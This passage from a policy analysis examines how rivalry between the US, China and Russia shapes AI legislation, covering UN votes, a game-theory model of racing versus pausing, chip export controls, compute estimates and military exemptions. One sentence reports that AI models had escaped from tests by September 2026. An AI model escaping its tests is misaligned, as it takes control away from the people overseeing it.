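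The accord could still help with a future agreement. If American companies got used to outside audits, negotiators could propose the same audits for Chinese companies. But Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt a promise that an American company could drop without breaking the law. A federal statute such as the FRONTIER Act would make the promise more credible, and Congress can pass one without waiting for a treaty.

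### Two decisions at the United Nations

In November 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua sponsored it with Russia. The resolution calls for wider access to technology and warns against a few companies and states monopolising AI. It also supports human rights throughout an AI system's life and explicitly excludes military use, according to CNews. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

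Russia's deputy representative, Dmitry Chumakov, blamed Western countries for opposing a simple text. But the 42 abstentions suggest that the doubts went beyond the West. According to Vedomosti, 140 countries supported a Chinese resolution on AI cooperation in July 2024. Both resolutions promised developing countries better access to AI, so Russia's difficulty may have had more to do with the text's wording, its co-sponsors or Russia's war in Ukraine than with that aim. General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding, and national parliaments don't ratify them.

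The second decision could eventually reach parliaments. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat (2026).

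The conference works by consensus, so either the United States or Russia can block a binding treaty. The Senate and the Duma will probably never vote on a non-binding text. A binding treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate and, if it limits weapons, a ratification law in Russia. In both countries, the executive's position in Geneva will decide whether legislators get to vote.

### Do exchanges between lawmakers make a difference?

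The best argument for such exchanges is that lawmakers use the same words, such as "safety" and "loss of control", to mean different things. Even in the US House, one bill defines loss of control very broadly and another doesn't define it. If lawmakers compared their definitions, they could at least avoid writing a treaty that each country would apply to different incidents.

China, Russia and Western countries wouldn't need to agree about democracy or values before cooperating on AI. The *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, draws on 714 policy documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO, and argues that countries can cooperate in specific fields without accepting a full set of common principles. This is plausible for work such as incident reporting. The evidence is weaker for China and Russia, which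 belong to the UN and the World Trade Organization but not to the OECD or NATO. Policy documents also can't show whether governments did what they wrote.

Involving legislators in talks between rivals has a good precedent. In 1985 the US Senate set up a group of members to observe arms control negotiations with the Soviet Union. They met negotiators in Geneva and could raise objections while the text could still be changed. The Senate approved the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 1988 by 93 votes to 5. The group was only partly responsible for this, since President Reagan was a popular conservative who could reassure sceptical Republicans. But it gave senators an understanding of the treaty that they could not have got from a short debate before the vote.

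The case against expecting legislators to help is strongest for China and Russia. Their governments created and joined WAICO with no visible influence from individual legislators, and Russia's parliament wasn't asked. Volodin can propose an expert council but can't commit the Russian security services to sharing information with it. A member of the National People's Congress Standing Committee who became convinced that frontier models need outside inspection would still have to persuade the ministries and the Party leadership. Legislators can also use such meetings to present official positions, as Boyarsky did with his advice on traditional values.

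The value of an exchange therefore depends on who attends. For the United States, it makes sense to include senators from both parties early, because their votes could decide whether the Senate approves a treaty. A meeting would be more useful if China sent officials from the Cyberspace Administration and the ministries that write AI rules, and Russia sent officials from its digital ministry and security agencies. A meeting of deputies alone could still produce a useful glossary, but it would not include the people who would have to open a laboratory to inspectors.

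## Does competition between states weaken AI legislation?

Fear of losing to China has helped hold back AI legislation in the US Congress, but rivalry between states hasn't stopped American states, the EU or China from adding safety rules. In Russia, rivalry explains the support for domestic models better than it explains the lack of safety duties. Rivalry also makes some laws easier to pass, above all limits on chip exports.

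### The argument as a game

Suppose two countries would both be safer if each restrained its AI developers. A law that slows developers in one country lets those in the other get ahead. A legislature that expects its rival not to regulate therefore has a reason not to regulate either, even if it would vote for limits that applied to both countries.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state's expected payoff is:

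P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

*s* is the state's safety level and *r* is its rival's. Pausing gives a level of 1 and racing gives 0.85, so if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the loser gets nothing). *C* is the harm from a catastrophe, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.

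The table applies the formula to two equally strong countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, and shows country A's payoffs. If one country races while the other pauses, the racing country's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 82%. Country B faces the same choice as country A.

| Country A's choice | C = 1, B pauses | C = 1, B races | C = 3, B pauses | C = 3, B races |
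|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| Race | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.33 | −0.03 |

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 0.28 each, although they would get 0.50 each if neither raced.

If a catastrophe is three times as bad, A should pause if B pauses and race if B races. Katzke and Futerman (2025) call this a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* and think it describes the race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. A credible promise to pause if the other side does could then be enough to get both to pause. With these settings, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when C reaches about 1.6, and when C is above about 8.9, a country should pause even if its rival races.

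These numbers only illustrate the reasoning. The 15% comes from expert surveys, and nobody knows how much harm a catastrophe would do. Most AI laws also slow developers much less than a pause would, and remove less of the risk. Unlike a unified state, a legislature contains competing interests. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that parties competing for the next election may act against their country's long-term interest.

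### When the argument fails

The argument is weakest when an accident mainly harms the country that allowed it. If a chatbot encourages teenagers in Ohio to hurt themselves, American families suffer whatever China's rules are, so Congress would gain nothing by waiting for China to act. The same is true of an AI agent that hacks domestic hospitals. A country can restrain its own developers and still suffer from a rival's mistake only when the danger crosses borders.

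The argument also assumes that regulation slows development and that a lead lasts. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes both assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that drops its safety rules may get only a short advantage. Abiri also argues that clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty. However, much of the research behind that claim concerns environmental regulation. A carmaker can sell a cleaner engine, but a laboratory that has to delay a model for outside testing may only lose time.

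Market-access rules don't fit the argument well either. The EU's requirements apply to American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe as well as European ones, so they don't put European companies at a disadvantage in that market.

### How American politicians use China

In May 2025 the US House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which never became law. Supporters said the country needed the ban to beat China. At a hearing that month, Senator Ted Cruz argued for beating China through innovation instead of burdening developers with "European-style regulations". OpenAI and Google made similar arguments when they asked the federal government to override state laws, according to Abiri. That November, President Trump demanded a single federal standard and warned that China could otherwise "easily catch" the United States (IBTimes UK, *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow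 China To Beat US*, 2025).

Rivalry between countries is a reason to override state laws only if the federal rules are lighter or much simpler to follow. A single federal standard could instead be stricter than all of the state laws.

By September 2026 AI models had escaped from tests and the heads of leading laboratories had called for a slowdown. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" that would let the country keep its edge, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). The best evidence that fear of losing this edge affected policy is The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*, which draws on people familiar with the administration's internal discussions. It reports that officials were wary of undercutting the American lead, and describes Trump's June order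 on AI cybersecurity as largely toothless.

Trump softened his tone after the midterm elections. In an interview recorded on 6 November, he said "I don't mind guardrails" and offered to work with Democrats on them, but he did not want rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). He added that China "has no guardrails" (Financial Express, *China has no guardrails*).

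That is wrong. A Chinese company has to assess its chatbot, file it with the internet regulator and label its output, and no American federal law requires any of this. China's binding rules do little about models that companies use only internally, but most American law has the same gap.

On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). Bloomberg quoted him as saying "robust regulation" instead. The difference matters because a president who rejects only "globalist" rules could still sign an American safety law.

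### The Nvidia hearing

On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, about chips that had reached China despite American export controls. Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China but denied that the company had knowingly broken the rules.

The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said "losing this race is not an option" and wanted the route to China "slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, evidently did not think competing with China required leaving American developers alone. She wanted tighter chip controls and also promised to fight to "rein in unlimited development" of AI, according to the transcript published by Hendrix.

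Two bills that would tighten chip controls, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, have support from both parties, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, went further in a letter to the commerce secretary, proposing to cap China's total AI computing power at 10% of America's, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*.

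So rivalry does not make members of Congress reluctant to regulate in general, since they are willing to cost one of America's most valuable companies a lot of sales if they think China would lose more. But Warren told the hearing that Huang had lobbied successfully against similar provisions in the previous year's defence bill. If so, corporate lobbying can defeat a measure that rivalry encourages, and it may also explain some of the resistance to safety bills that politicians attribute to competition with China.

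### Did chip controls change Chinese regulation?

Chinese official texts usually pair "development" with "security". Article 3 of the 2023 generative AI measures gives them equal weight, and the five-year plan reviewed in March 2026 calls for both faster breakthroughs in chips and models and risk management. The plan builds on a policy of bringing AI into 90% of the economy by 2030, according to The Star. Officials can cite the pair to justify either looser or stricter rules, so the wording alone doesn't show which aim takes priority.

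Some evidence suggests that competition has loosened China's rules. The draft of the 2023 measures included general licensing and a demand for truthful output that no chatbot could meet, and regulators dropped both. Abiri cites Angela Zhang's argument that lenient rules can give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. But regulators kept the security assessments and the licence-like filing. Abiri accepts that the evidence is more circumstantial than it is for Washington, because Chinese officials deliberate in private.

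American chip controls, which began in October 2022, have affected Chinese industrial policy. In DigiChina's forum on the new plan, the analyst Paul Triolo notes that officials wrote the previous plan before most of the controls existed, and that the new one is much more explicit about overcoming bottlenecks. Kendra Schaefer sees a push to use existing chips more efficiently. The state wants to pool computing power nationally, stop local governments from building wasteful data centres, and move companies onto large cloud platforms.

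It is much less clear that chip controls affected safety rules. Four of the five main sets of Chinese AI rules took effect after the controls began, including the strict ones on AI companions. A shortage of chips could make officials more reluctant to burden companies, but it could also mean that regulation slows companies less, since the shortage is already holding them back.

The controls may have done more harm to trust. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development, he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times saw this as an attempt to "curb China's AI development". A Chinese official who already believes that could easily dismiss the safety argument too.

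### Russia's dependence on Chinese models

Russia's 2026 law gives technological independence as a reason for supporting domestic models. Alexander Sidyakin, who chairs the Duma's AI committee, said that the next war would involve widespread use of AI and very little human participation, and that Russia must develop its own technology and rely less on foreign products, according to the Ukrainian news site UA.News. He concluded that Russia should build faster, but the failures of AI agents he had warned about would be harder to stop in an army that removes people from its decisions.

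Russian companies are meanwhile moving towards Chinese models. UA.News names Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, and says the shift sped up in 2026. It gives no figures, but its account fits Russian developers' complaint that most of them build on open foreign models. A free Chinese model may be the obvious choice for a Russian company, but for the state it replaces dependence on one foreign country with dependence on another, much friendlier one.

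Competition between states explains the law's subsidies and its preference for domestic models much better than it explains the missing safety duties. Some deputies worried about falling behind, but most recorded objections to the March draft were practical or legal. Russia is too far behind the leading AI developers to overtake them by dropping a testing requirement. It could also require safety tests only for imported models, which would both protect users and help Russian developers.

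### Who can afford to slow down?

The United States has a large lead over China in estimated computing power. Epoch AI's study of 6 November 2026, summarised in its *AI data centers*, found that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rising to 141,000 in early 2028.

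Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* ("China Has the Energy, but Not the Chips") explains that the study inferred these figures largely from satellite images of cooling equipment. China has enough electricity, but Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work with the same power. Huawei also lacks high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

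A single site is weak evidence about a whole country, and the national totals are much less certain. ChinaTalk estimated China's total in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in April 2026, but expected the estimate to be right only within a factor of ten. The technology site ServerNews reports higher figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants stricter controls.

| Measure | Estimate |
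|---|---|
| Computing power available to China, ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 million H100 equivalents |
| Computing power available to China, Institute for Progress, October 2026 | 4.6 million H100 equivalents, including about 1 million rented abroad |
| American advantage in computing power for training | About 16 times |
| Delay between American and Chinese frontier models | About 6.5 months |

The last two rows, both from the Institute for Progress, are the most useful for legislators. American companies have sixteen times the computing power of Chinese companies, but this has given them a lead of only about half a year, partly because Chinese developers train their models on the output of American ones.

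The American lead of about 6.5 months still leaves time for many safety rules. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day and 90-day suspensions add up to about four and a half months, so the United States would stay ahead even if every leading American model were delayed that long once. But if American developers worked permanently at 80% of their previous speed and Chinese developers kept theirs, the lead would disappear in about 32 months (6.5 ÷ 0.2). It might last longer, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to learn from.

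In theory, a wider gap between two countries makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, with the same winner-takes-all settings as before, a country with a 95% chance of winning an equal contest should pause whatever its rival does. The country behind should still race unless a catastrophe would be about 3.9 times as bad as winning would be good, compared with 1.6 times when the two are level. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* uses the model to criticise Amodei's plan, arguing that convincing China of the danger matters more than reducing its supply of chips.

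American leaders have drawn opposite conclusions from the country's lead in AI. According to Kommersant, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States was in a position to seek an agreement with China on AI because American companies were winning. Four months later, Trump cited the lead as a reason not to slow down.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead the US would need to be before it could regulate the speed of AI development. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that people still fear China despite evidence of an American lead because they switch to other measures, such as China's electricity supply or its number of engineers. A legislator could test the argument that the US needs a sufficient lead before it regulates by asking its supporters to say in advance how large that lead must be.

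Europe has much less computing power to protect. According to the Carnegie Endowment, all of its major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Strict duties for frontier developers therefore place little burden on European companies today, though they could discourage new companies.

### What military exemptions leave out

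Rivalry has its clearest effect on military AI, which all three general sets of rules leave at least partly to other authorities.

| | What the general AI rules leave out | Who can set separate rules |
|---|---|---|
| EU | AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Member states |
| Russia | No automatic exemption, but separate rules are possible for defence, security, policing and many other state functions | Parliament by law, or the president by decree |
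| China | Generative AI that nobody offers to the public, which covers internal military systems | The Central Military Commission, for the armed forces |

The EU's military exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for military purposes, so a company that sells the same system to an army and to hospitals must still follow the AI Act for the civilian version. Each member state decides how to supervise its own military systems, so oversight depends on how much its parliament can find out.

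Russia's list is much longer. The Moscow City News Agency reports that it includes covert police investigations, public order, road safety, action against "extremism", diplomacy and public administration in general. The president could therefore set separate rules for most AI the Russian state uses, without a vote in the Duma. Russian authorities have classed opposition groups as extremist, so this power could affect how the state uses AI against critics.

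In China, the Central Military Commission writes the armed forces' regulations, and the Data Security Law leaves the rules on military data to it. The commission formally answers to the NPC but in practice to the Party leadership.

These exemptions matter more because armies use some of the same technology as civilians. According to press reports cited by Kommersant, American forces used Anthropic's Claude to plan operations against Venezuela and Iran. A general-purpose model can therefore go through civilian safety tests and then be given new tools and permissions in a military system that the civilian regulator never sees. If the model then behaved unexpectedly, the regulator and the legislators who wrote the reporting rules might not hear about it.

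Governments have good reasons to keep some of this secret, since publishing a weakness in a military system would help an enemy. But secrecy also makes the competition argument harder to test. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two competing firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities. Two armies would face the same problem. Legislators could still get some information in closed sessions of parliamentary committees.

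### Safety proposals made despite the rivalry

Fear of China does not always prevent regulation. In 2026, Illinois and China adopted new safety rules, and the EU's duties for developers of the largest models became enforceable. In Congress, Lieu and Moran introduced their kill switch bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, although China had not offered any matching limits in the meantime. The disclosure concerned damage that an American developer had done to a domestic company, and the competition argument is weakest in such cases.

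Amodei's position changed in a similar way. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that in September 2026 he proposed independent evaluators inside every frontier laboratory, a common pace for companies in democratic countries, and then talks with China. He still thinks the American lead limits how far companies can slow down. But according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he now treats the lead as time to work on safety, and in a second essay he opposed a broad override of state laws.

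None of the federal proposals had become law by early December, so these examples don't refute the competition argument, but they do show that proposals, state laws and a voluntary accord without penalties are possible despite rivalry. How much rivalry contributed to the failure to pass a federal law is harder to determine, because the Senate's 60-vote rule, corporate lobbying and the dispute over state laws would all have slowed a bill even if China had no AI industry.
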